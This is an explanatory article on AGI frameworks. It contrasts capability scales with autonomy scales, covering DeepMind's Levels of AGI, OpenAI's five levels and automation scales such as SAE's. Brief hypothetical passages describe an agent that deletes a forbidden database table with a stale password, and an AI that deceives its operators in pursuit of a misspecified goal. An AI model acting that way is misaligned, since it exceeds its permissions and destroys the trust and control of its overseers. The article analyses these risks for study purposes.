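# Capability levels and autonomy levels as separate measures in AGI frameworks

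## What capability and autonomy levels measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers disagree about where that threshold lies, so several groups have proposed scales that describe progress in levels. Some frameworks have two scales, one rating what a system can do and the other rating how independently of people it acts. The best-known pair comes from Google DeepMind, whose autonomy scale runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent.

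The reason for keeping two scales is easiest to see in a case where only one of them moves. Suppose a company sells the same language model in three products for programmers. One is a question box: the programmer types a question about some code and reads the answer. Another is an assistant that writes a correction and waits for the programmer to approve it. The third works unattended overnight, going through a list of reported faults, writing corrections, testing them and publishing those that pass. What changed from one product to the next? The model's abilities did not, since all three run the same trained network with the same knowledge and the same weaknesses. The company changed who decides that a correction goes ahead, and how long the model runs before anyone looks at its work. (It also gave the overnight product tools that the question box lacks, which is a separate change and an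 easy one to overlook.)

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, draws much the same contrast between a system that answers and stops and one that chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at each stage. Autonomy in this sense depends on how a system is engineered and deployed, and does not imply that the system is conscious.

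A capability level rates how well a system can perform and over how wide a range of tasks. In *Position*, the paper that sets out DeepMind's scheme, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) call the depth of a system's abilities "performance" and their breadth "generality". They want the rating to rest on what a system can demonstrably do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. An AI able to replace a worker would receive the same rating even if law or public opinion prevented it from replacing anyone.

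Researchers have not agreed on a unit of capability. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares DeepMind's levels with a battery of tests based on a psychological theory of human intelligence, and with François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. Aguilera Briones argues that the three measure different quantities and are not rival estimates of the same one. The paper also examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance could support that claim, not the psychological or skill-learning definitions. A capability level therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme was used to assign it.

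### Three meanings of autonomy

An autonomy level is a rating of how far a system acts without human involvement. Writers on AI use the word "autonomy" in at least three senses.

Some writers use "autonomy" to mean *autonomous capacity*, which is how much a system could do successfully without human help. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers test AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. It defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. Researchers can test for autonomy in this sense, just as they can test for skill at mathematics.

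Others mean *permitted autonomy*: how much a system's designers and operators allow it to do without human involvement. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that want to deploy agents, includes such a scale. At its fourth level, an agent coordinates broad approved tasks under supervision, but nobody routinely approves its individual consequential actions. The framework states that the scale is not a capability score. An organisation may authorise less than its technology could support, and a successful technical demonstration does not count as permission.

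The remaining meaning is *exercised autonomy*, which is how much a system does without human involvement in actual use. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* reports this as the predominant definition in robotics, where autonomy is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. It counts only what the system did during its evaluation, even if the design allowed more.

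What a system is able to do often differs from what it is permitted to do. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that is able to administer medication but is not thereby authorised to do so in a clinic. Likewise, a robot that runs unattended in a warehouse may have no authority to do so in a care home. The proposal treats the robot's capability as fixed and only the authorisation as varying with the place, which seems too simple, since a robot that moves well between shelves may move badly among frail people. The medication example is clearer, as is the one in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which has separate scales for what an agent is technically able to do and what it may do. It describes a data-engineering agent already in use at a company, rated high for capability and deliberately lower for allowed autonomy because of the risk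 of the work, how easily people could reverse the agent's actions, and how ready the organisation was. A system may also hold broad permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out.

The autonomy a system is permitted can differ from the autonomy it exercises. A programmer may switch off the approval step in a coding assistant but still read every change before it goes out, so the permitted autonomy is high and the exercised autonomy is low. When a system exercises more autonomy than it was given, that is a security failure. For example, an agent told to leave the live database alone might delete a table using an old password that still works.

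The autonomy a system exercises can differ from its capacity for autonomy. The question box in the opening example exercises almost none, although the model inside it could do a night's work with the right tools. If the overnight product is given a job beyond its model's ability, it may run unsupervised for eight hours and leave the staff a long chain of corrections built on an early mistake. That night's work would rate high on autonomy exercised but low on capacity.

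Of the three, capacity is closest to capability, because it is itself an ability. To finish a long job alone, a system has to detect its own errors, recover from them, and recognise when to ask for help. Capacity and capability level are related but not the same, since a system can score well on hard questions taken one at a time and still lose track of a task with two hundred steps. Permission, by contrast, is a decision that some person or organisation makes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* gives two examples showing that skill and authority need not go together. A program that investigates faults becomes more capable when it starts to choose its own diagnostic queries, but it gains no right to change anything. A simple controller can carry out one pre-approved repair with no human in the loop, even though it has no general ability to diagnose faults.

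### Definitions that put both on one ladder

Some of the most widely quoted definitions of AGI do not make these distinctions. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans is a matter of capability, but "highly autonomous" could have any of the three meanings above. If it refers to capacity, the definition sensibly requires the system to do the work by itself, without a person correcting it. If it refers to permission or exercise, a company that built such a system but had a person approve each action would not have built AGI, and could turn the system into AGI by changing a setting.

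The capacity reading is more charitable and is probably how most readers understand the phrase. Morris and colleagues make a related criticism, that defining AGI by valuable work seems to require deployment, because a system produces economic value only when someone uses it. They prefer to ask whether a system *could* substitute for labour, and conclude that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

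OpenAI has continued to use the term "AGI" without clarifying what it means. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity without defining AGI. At the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a judgement about history rather than a report that the model had passed some test for AGI, which seems right. But the phrase leaves unclear whether the era begins with what models can do or with how much people delegate to them.

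OpenAI's internal scale combines the two measures more systematically. In July 2024 the company showed its staff five levels, which Bloomberg described in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*. Level 1 covers chatbots that can converse. Level 2, "Reasoners", covers systems that solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3, "Agents", covers systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Level 4 systems can come up with innovations, and level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation.

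The step from chatbots to reasoners is a gain in ability. The step from reasoners to agents is partly a gain in ability, since a system needs new skills to stay on course for several days, but it is also a change in what people let the system do. The step to innovators is a gain in ability, and the step to organisations seems to require both more ability and more permission. The levels work well enough as a forecast of the order in which products will appear, but less well as a measurement. For example, a system that can produce original inventions, but whose owner only allows it to answer questions, is at level 4 if judged by its best work and below level 3 if judged by what it does on a user's behalf.

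The Axios article *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) added to the confusion. It said that neither OpenAI's five levels nor DeepMind's mention the possibility of AI becoming autonomous, by which it meant acting on its own initiative without human direction. But the DeepMind paper includes a separate autonomy scale, and most of the frameworks don't need such a strong sense of the word. A system that works for three days towards a goal its user set has exercised considerable autonomy, even though it didn't choose the goal.

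Even the word "agent" has some of this ambiguity. Lassiter and Bent quote two definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. In OpenAI's definition, "independently" refers to supervision and "accomplish" refers to success, so read literally, it excludes an unsupervised system that keeps failing. Anthropic's definition is based on who controls the steps and doesn't mention success.

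### Scales from automation research

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before anyone proposed levels of AGI. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-level scale that is still in use. The report is about how people at the surface should share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a set of options, then a shorter list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 the computer acts first and tells the human progressively less about what it did, until at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

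This scale measures who decides and who acts, not the quality of the computer's recommendations, so a computer that makes bad decisions could still be at level 10. The opening example fits the scale fairly well. The question box is near level 4, the assistant that waits for approval is at level 5, and the overnight product is at level 7 if it leaves a report for the morning.

A single autonomy rating can hide differences within a task, however, because a designer can automate its parts unequally. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rated four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that collects and interprets sensor readings by itself but leaves every decision to an operator rates high on the first two stages and low on the others.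 Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they held that automation changes what the human does as well as replacing part of it. Their method used the machine's reliability to help choose a level but not to define it, so capability was already separate from the autonomy rating.

The most familiar scale is the six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, with the driver watching the road at both levels. At level 3 the system drives in certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the system drives only within set limits, such as the mapped streets of one city. Level 5 removes those limits. The manufacturer assigns the level according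 to what it designed the feature to do, so the level reflects the intended division of labour (permitted autonomy, in the terms used above) and does not measure how well the system drives. A slow driverless shuttle on a fixed route can have a higher level than a motorway system that handles far more traffic at far higher speeds. Even this scale does not fully separate autonomy from capability, because levels 4 and 5 differ only in the range of conditions the system can handle, which is a kind of generality.

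Bloomberg and Axios compared the AGI scales to the SAE levels of driving automation, and Morris and colleagues cite the SAE levels as a precedent for their own. The similarity is mostly in format. DeepMind's capability scale ranks how well a system performs compared with skilled adults, which the SAE levels do not measure.

### Two questions about the separation

Whether capability and autonomy are independent measures depends on what autonomy means. If it means the capacity to do a job unaided, the two are not entirely independent, because that capacity is part of capability. If it means permission to act unaided, they appear independent in principle, because an operator can restrict a highly capable system or let a weak one act freely. Whether operators do so in practice, or grant systems more permission as they become more capable, is an empirical question about how people and companies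 behave.

Morris and colleagues hold that measuring capability and autonomy separately makes risk clearer, because looking at a model's capabilities together with how people use it allows finer judgements than looking at capabilities alone. *ARC* goes further and proposes that the evidence needed to justify a deployment should rise with every step in autonomy. *AI-GRACE*, however, does not treat its scale of authorised independence as a measure of risk, and notes that a recommendation can have serious effects even when the system carries nothing out. If that is right, a low autonomy level may reassure people more than it should, and how much it ought to reassure them depends on what else changes when someone adjusts the autonomy setting.

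## Google DeepMind's levels of performance and levels of autonomy

The two scales come from a position paper that Morris and seven other DeepMind researchers circulated in 2023 and presented in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Some researchers were already calling existing chatbots AGI, while others expected AI to outperform people broadly within about a decade. Morris and colleagues wanted a common vocabulary for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including the Turing test, comparisons with the human brain and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them.

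On these principles, a definition of AGI should depend on what a system accomplishes, not how, so a system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking to qualify. The definition should count depth as well as breadth, because a model that attempts any task but is often wrong has only breadth. The tasks should be cognitive rather than physical, and include metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help. They should resemble work that people value outside the laboratory, even if such tests are harder to score automatically. The definition should also mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

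The remaining principle, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment", bases a rating on what a system can demonstrably do. This keeps deployment, and with it autonomy, out of the definition. If the definition required deployment, a developer would have to release a possibly dangerous system before being able to rate it. Morris and colleagues rely on this principle when they discuss tests for skills such as deception or advanced biochemistry, which developers can run in a sealed environment because the rating doesn't depend on deployment.

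### Performance and generality

The capability rating combines performance and generality. Performance measures depth by comparing a system with people on a given task. Generality measures breadth and has only two values, narrow and general. Narrow systems do a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The placements below come from the 2023 paper and don't cover today's models.

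| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, detectors of abusive comments | None yet |
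| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet; such a system would be artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, competes only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so a Competent system is a good deal better than the average member of the public at most specialised work. Level 1 uses a different yardstick, the unskilled person, which makes the step from level 1 to level 2 much larger than the labels suggest. (Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso", and some later work still uses that name.)

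A general system's rating is the minimum standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models as Emerging AGI. Competent AGI best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, although they think OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour is closer to Exceptional AGI.

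Nobody can yet calculate a general rating exactly, because the paper doesn't list the tasks or fix the share of them that a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They propose a benchmark that testers would keep adding new tasks to. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

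The split between narrow and general is also coarse, because a program that plays only chess and one that plays every board game well both count as narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) therefore uses five steps of generality. Lassiter and Bent describe them as ranging from mastery of one task, to related kinds of task, to unrelated kinds, and finally to the full range of human cognitive work.

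The performance rating also depends partly on deployment. DALL-E 2 counts as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, despite errors such as hands with the wrong number of fingers. But Morris and colleagues add that in practice it may be only Competent, because most users don't know how to write the prompts that produce its best work. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use. This is in tension with the principle of rating potential, since a better menu of options could raise DALL-E 2's practical rating without any change to the model. A better menu would also change how people work with the system, which the autonomy scale is supposed to measure.

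### The autonomy scale and unlocking

Earlier automation scales measure how much control a designer gives the machine. Morris and colleagues instead describe six levels of autonomy by how people and AI work together. They cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that high automation and high human control can coexist, as they do in a camera that sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot.

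| Autonomy level | Who does what | Examples | Capability that unlocks it | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching on paper; typing in a text editor | None needed | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and gives the AI routine parts of it | Using a search engine, a grammar checker, or an app that translates a sign | Possible: Emerging Narrow AI. Likely: Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
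| 2: Consultant | The AI plays a substantial part, but only when a human calls on it | Having a model summarise documents or write code; choosing most entertainment through a recommender system | Possible: Competent Narrow AI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess program; socialising with AI characters | Possible: Emerging AGI. Likely: Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
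| 4: Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it, gives feedback or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Possible: Exceptional Narrow AI. Likely: Expert AGI | Society-wide listlessness; mass loss of jobs; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants that act by themselves (not yet unlocked, in the paper's judgement) | Likely: Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

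A capability level "unlocks" an autonomy level when it makes it possible, or likely, that people will successfully deploy and adopt that way of working. Capability thus sets a ceiling on the autonomy that will work well, and designers and users choose a level at or below it. The ceiling applies to success. Nothing in the scheme prevents a company from letting a weak model run unattended; the prediction is that the results will be poor or that customers won't take to it. (Whether these predictions have held is a separate question, which needs evidence about how people use AI.)

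General systems unlock autonomy at lower performance levels than narrow ones. A narrow system probably has to be Expert before people will use it as a consultant, but a general system only has to be an Emerging AGI. This is because a general rating is the minimum level a model reaches on most tasks. A model rated as Emerging AGI may perform at the Competent or even Expert level on some tasks, and people will consult it on those. The general rating is therefore a weak guide to how much autonomy a model can handle on a particular job, such as reconciling a company's accounts, because that depends on how well the model does that job.

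Morris and colleagues are as interested in lower levels of autonomy as in higher ones. Even when cars that drive themselves in all conditions are widely available, they write, someone might still choose a car with no automation for several reasons: learners need to practise, enthusiasts like driving, examiners have to see whether licence candidates can drive, and drivers may need to take over when sensors fail or the weather is extreme. By the same reasoning, a developer could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone, or give it different levels of autonomy in different settings.

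The learner, the enthusiast and the examiner illustrate the independence of the two scales. In each case the activity is only worthwhile if a person does it, so a more capable car would not change who drives. The bad-weather case instead illustrates the link between the scales, because the person takes the wheel when failed sensors leave the car unable to drive well.

### One language model on both scales

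The September 2023 version of ChatGPT has a capability rating of Emerging AGI, for the reasons given above, and this rating does not depend on how people use it.

A system's autonomy level depends on how it is used. If a teacher writes a letter to parents and asks ChatGPT to correct the punctuation, ChatGPT is a tool (level 1), because the teacher controls the task and hands over a routine part of it. If the teacher asks it to summarise twenty pages of new government guidance, it is a consultant (level 2), because it plays a substantial part but only when asked. If the teacher talks to ChatGPT as it plays an invented character, and they make up a story together, the use resembles the paper's level 3 example of socialising with AI characters.

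"Levels of AGI" also predicts which performance levels unlock each level of autonomy. An Emerging AGI is likely to work as a consultant and could possibly work as a collaborator. Autonomy Level 4, where the AI leads and people assist, is likely to work only with an Expert AGI. The framework would therefore predict failure if the school asked ChatGPT, an Emerging AGI, to redesign the curriculum and had teachers fill in details at its request.

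The last step is to identify the risks, which change with the use. The teacher might gradually forget how to punctuate, might trust a summary that left out an important duty, or might grow attached to the character. None of these risks can be inferred from the label "Emerging AGI" alone, which is the practical reason for having a second scale. Nearly all the examples in the paper's table of autonomy levels are activities, such as revising, summarising or training. A model has no autonomy level until someone uses it for something, so the scale mostly rates exercised autonomy, in the terms introduced earlier.

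### Where capability enters the autonomy scale

The framework uses "expert" on both scales, with different meanings. At level 3 for performance, it means better than 90% of skilled adults, and at level 4 for autonomy, it means that the AI leads the work. The two are easy to confuse, especially since Expert AGI is also the capability that makes "AI as an Expert" likely. A reader who learns that a hospital uses "expert-level AI" can't tell whether the system reads scans very well or directs the doctors. The word "agent" can also mislead readers. Lassiter and Bent point out that reserving it for full autonomy departs from its older meaning, and that most of what developers call AI agents are not fully autonomous.

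A more serious problem is that some steps on the autonomy scale measure how much the AI contributes rather than how independently it acts. A grammar checker and a code-writing model both run only when a person uses them. The scale classes the grammar checker as a tool and the code-writing model as a consultant because writing code is a larger contribution than fixing commas, and a system makes larger contributions mainly by being more capable.

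Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman Narrow AI. Protein folding is also their example of autonomy level 4, where the AI drives the interaction. In ordinary use, though, a biologist chooses a protein, enters its sequence, reads the predicted structure and decides what to do next, so AlphaFold is a consultant at most. The level 4 placement seems to reflect how important AlphaFold's answer is to the research, since the program plays no part in running it. A research system that chose its own proteins and experiments would fit level 4 better.

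As Morris and colleagues define it, a fully autonomous AI (level 5) can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult humans. "Aligned" here means roughly that it does what people want it to do. A powerful, unsupervised system that pursues a goal its owners would reject and never consults anyone would therefore not reach level 5, even though it is fully autonomous in the ordinary sense. No other level fits it either, because levels 1 to 4 all give a human some part in the work.

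The extra conditions are sensible because the scale describes ways of working that people could successfully adopt, and few people would keep an assistant that worked against them. But they make level 5 partly a judgement that the system behaves well, which is awkward in a scheme for assessing risk. The table lists misalignment as an example risk of level 5, although the definition of level 5 includes alignment. These are consistent only if the risk is that people grant full autonomy to a system that can't be trusted with it. In that case, the scale needs to record both how much autonomy people have granted and how much the system can safely be given.

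Knowing when to ask for help also appears on both scales. The paper lists it among the metacognitive skills that any test of AGI should include, and autonomy levels 3, 4 and 5 need it to work well. The capability rating therefore already includes part of what the upper autonomy levels require.

The unlocking column does not clearly account for self-driving cars. A car that drives itself everywhere would do its whole job without a person, but it would be a narrow system, Exceptional or Superhuman by the paper's estimate. The column lists only general capability levels as unlocking full autonomy. Either the car counts as fully autonomous and the column is incomplete, or level 5 tacitly requires autonomy over a wide range of tasks. The second reading fits the example of a personal assistant, but it makes generality part of the autonomy scale, as at the top of the SAE driving scale.

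### What the listed risks depend on

The risks in the table of autonomy levels have several different causes, so the table is weaker evidence than it first appears that using two scales makes risk clearer.

Over-trust depends a good deal on the interface, such as whether a summary includes its sources or uses a confident tone. A recommender system can radicalise people because of what its designers trained it to promote, and this matters to society because millions of people use it. Concentration of power depends on who owns the most capable systems. Society-wide listlessness and the decline of human exceptionalism would follow, if at all, from very wide adoption rather than any single deployment, and perhaps just from people knowing that such systems exist.

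Job losses show the problem most clearly, since the paper links them to both scales. The table lists mass displacement of labour as a risk of autonomy level 4, while the text lists economic disruption and job displacement as risks of Expert AGI, a capability level. The text seems more accurate. If a consultant-level coding model lets one programmer do the work of three, two may lose their jobs, even though the model never acted without being asked. Similarly, the text associates extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, while the table places misalignment at autonomy level 5.

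The overlap arises because the table pairs each step up in autonomy with a step up in the capability that unlocks it, so a reader can't tell which of the two produces the new risk. Leaving out the zero levels, five levels of general performance and five of autonomy can be combined in twenty-five ways. The table lists risks for five autonomy levels, each paired with the capabilities that suit it. It has no entry for a superintelligence that people use only as a consultant, or for an Emerging AGI left in charge of a power station, and a second scale would be most useful for those combinations. The paper does present the entries as examples and calls for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level.

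According to the paper, progress to Expert AGI probably reduces some risks, such as a system doing its task wrongly, while adding others. A single scale of danger would miss this, because a given level of autonomy could become safer in one respect and more dangerous in another as the model improves.

### How later work has read the scale

Aguilera Briones compares families of AGI definitions on several criteria, including whether a definition is explicit about autonomy. A definition can do well on this criterion whether or not it requires AGI to be autonomous. It does badly only if it doesn't mention autonomy or is vague about it, because a judge then can't tell whether a system that only answers prompts could qualify. Only DeepMind's scheme scores high, because it explicitly makes autonomy a separate dimension and not a condition of the AGI rating. OpenAI's charter, the definition based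 on human psychological tests and François Chollet's skill-learning measure score partial, and the popular definition of AGI as outperforming people at cognitive tasks scores low.

That verdict seems right within its limits, though one person assigned the scores and no second rater has checked them. DeepMind's scheme gets only a partial score on whether its definition yields a usable test, because it has no actual benchmark. The autonomy criterion also specifically includes autonomous goal-setting, which the DeepMind levels hardly grade. The scheme is clearer about where autonomy belongs than about what it is. Its table mentions coordination of goals at level 3 but doesn't specify whether a level 5 agent chooses its own goals or faithfully pursues its user's.

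Later readers have therefore interpreted the scale in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the DeepMind framework under definitions of AGI as autonomous goal-pursuit and describes it as charting the progress of capability along an autonomy axis. This merges two scales that the original paper separates, and it treats autonomy as the basis of a definition that excludes it. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and human researchers reviewed it.) Elsewhere, the report makes a distinction much closer to DeepMind's principle of potential. It separates the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from the dates when products put it to wide use and when it measurably affects society, so two forecasters who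 seem to disagree about AGI may be predicting different dates.

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, reads the levels in almost the opposite way, as a record of human deployment choices that leaves out a system's own capacity for self-direction. This reading fits the examples in the table better, though not the conditions attached to level 5. Presgraves proposes a scale to measure the missing capacity. Its central test is to remove every trigger (user requests, schedules and outside events) and see whether the system still does anything. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 2.29 out of 5 while engaged on a task and 0.57 when idle, and all its idle activity came from schedules that users had set. The only system that passed the test was a companion program that Presgraves had developed and also rated, so the comparison between products is weak evidence. It is still worth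 asking whether a system acts without a trigger, because DeepMind's levels don't distinguish independence from initiative. A coding agent that works alone for eight hours and then stops until someone gives it another job has a great deal of independence but no initiative.

People who rate actual agents have sometimes used other scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk (and a different scheme from the *ARC* proposal for robots), credits DeepMind's levels with making autonomy central to both capability and risk. However, it rates agents on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which is based on the user's role and ties autonomy to capability less closely than DeepMind's idea of unlocking does, because it treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow capability closely.

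### DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026) starts from the 2023 levels, and Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers. The new paper divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

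Testers would give a system a range of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms. The result is a profile with ten scores instead of a single level. The comparison group also changed from adults who have the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so percentiles in the two frameworks aren't equivalent. On a specialised subject such as law, a system could beat nearly everyone in a general sample and still do worse than most lawyers. Many of the necessary tests didn't exist, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google's announcement of the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to build the missing tests through a competition on the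 data-science site Kaggle.

The new framework has no autonomy scale. When Burnell and colleagues summarise the 2023 levels, they mention only that systems should be highly capable and highly general. They don't withdraw the autonomy levels or say why they left them out, but the omission is consistent with the principle of rating potential rather than deployment.

Several of the faculties together cover much of what a system needs to work alone. Executive functions include setting and keeping to goals, planning, and suppressing a habitual response when it is wrong. Metacognition includes knowing one's own limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing and correcting errors. Generation includes operating a computer and using tools. Together these abilities come close to autonomous capacity, but no score combines them. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan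 to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but note that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. They call these tendencies propensities, and they include the system's willingness to take risks and how far it acts in accordance with human values. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities outside the ten faculties, but say developers need good ways to measure them before making deployment decisions. They also insist that anyone deploying a system for a particular purpose should test it on the whole job, because cognitive scores can't replace that test. These distinctions separate three things that autonomy level 5 combines: knowing when to consult a person, which draws on metacognition; acting in an aligned way, which is a propensity; and working without oversight,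 which is a matter of deployment.

Measuring capability as a profile also changes how capability could unlock autonomy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a DeepMind paper from two months earlier, stress that leading models can perform like experts on many hard tasks and still fail at others that most people find simple. The 2023 paper had allowed that, because of such unevenness, a general system might be given more autonomy on its strongest tasks. Unevenness can also be a reason to limit autonomy, since a long job usually includes some of a model's weakest tasks. If a model writes excellent code but is poor at noticing its own mistakes, its coding skill is a bad guide to how long anyone should leave it unattended.

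## Autonomy levels defined by the user's role

Several steps on DeepMind's autonomy scale depend on how much the AI contributes to a task, and therefore on how capable it is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington avoid this by defining levels only by what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement (permitted autonomy, in the terms used earlier). They treat the level as a design decision, so a developer can make a highly capable agent check with its user before every action, or let a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined jobs. They call the agent's range of tools its agency and treat it separately.

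Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The levels measure how independent an agent is of its user, so a medical agent that takes step-by-step orders from a chatbot is at the lowest level of autonomy, even if no human sees the exchange.

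### One agent at five levels

Feng and colleagues explain the levels with one agent, whose model, tools and environment are the same at every level. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate it through its graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. At each level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

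At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and directs the work. The agent helps with whatever the user is doing. It suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts to analyse a dataset. The user stays in control throughout, so never has to take over from the agent. The agent may propose an action unprompted, but it needs approval before carrying it out, and it leaves matters of judgement, such as which sources to trust, to the user.

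The level 2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, assigning the reading and summarising to the agent and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis. They then work in parallel and keep each other informed. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it reports this and the user decides to skip the article. Either side can hand work to the other, and the user can take over at any point, for example if the agent starts inventing references. The two are in frequent contact, so there is no short list of occasions when the agent must ask the user.

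At level 3 the agent takes charge of the planning and most of the work, and the user becomes a consultant. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before the agent does any statistics, so the agent rewrites its plan. Later it asks which parts of the literature it should examine more closely and whether its references seem reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step, but may have no way to edit its work or take control. The agent has to ask for the user's expertise or preferences when it needs them, and for things only the user has, such as a password.

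The level 4 user is an approver. The agent shows the user its plan but doesn't wait for comments. Before it starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent must also ask the user before other consequential actions and when it meets an obstacle it can't overcome by itself. When it writes a report, for example, it chooses its own articles and datasets, and contacts the user only to get login details, to get an access key to an analysis tool, and to confirm that the report will be an informal document in bullet points. A level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report, whereas the level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to approve it, offering alternatives if the user refuses.

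At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch but can't give it instructions. The agent plans, searches, analyses data and writes the report without asking the user anything. If something blocks it, it keeps trying or changes its approach. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think the agents could be useful in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and on material so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

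The example makes a good case that a developer could build the same agent in five ways, but doing so takes more than changing a setting. A level 2 agent needs a shared view of progress and a way to hand over control, a level 3 agent needs a way to collect detailed feedback, and a level 4 agent needs a way to set conditions for approval.

An agent also needs skill to ask its user the right questions at the right time. At level 3 it has to judge what the user knows and when to raise a question, and at level 4 it has to recognise which actions are consequential. A developer can choose level 3 for a model that is bad at this, but the agent may then ask too rarely or about the wrong things. The agent can therefore behave at a different level from the one the developer designed.

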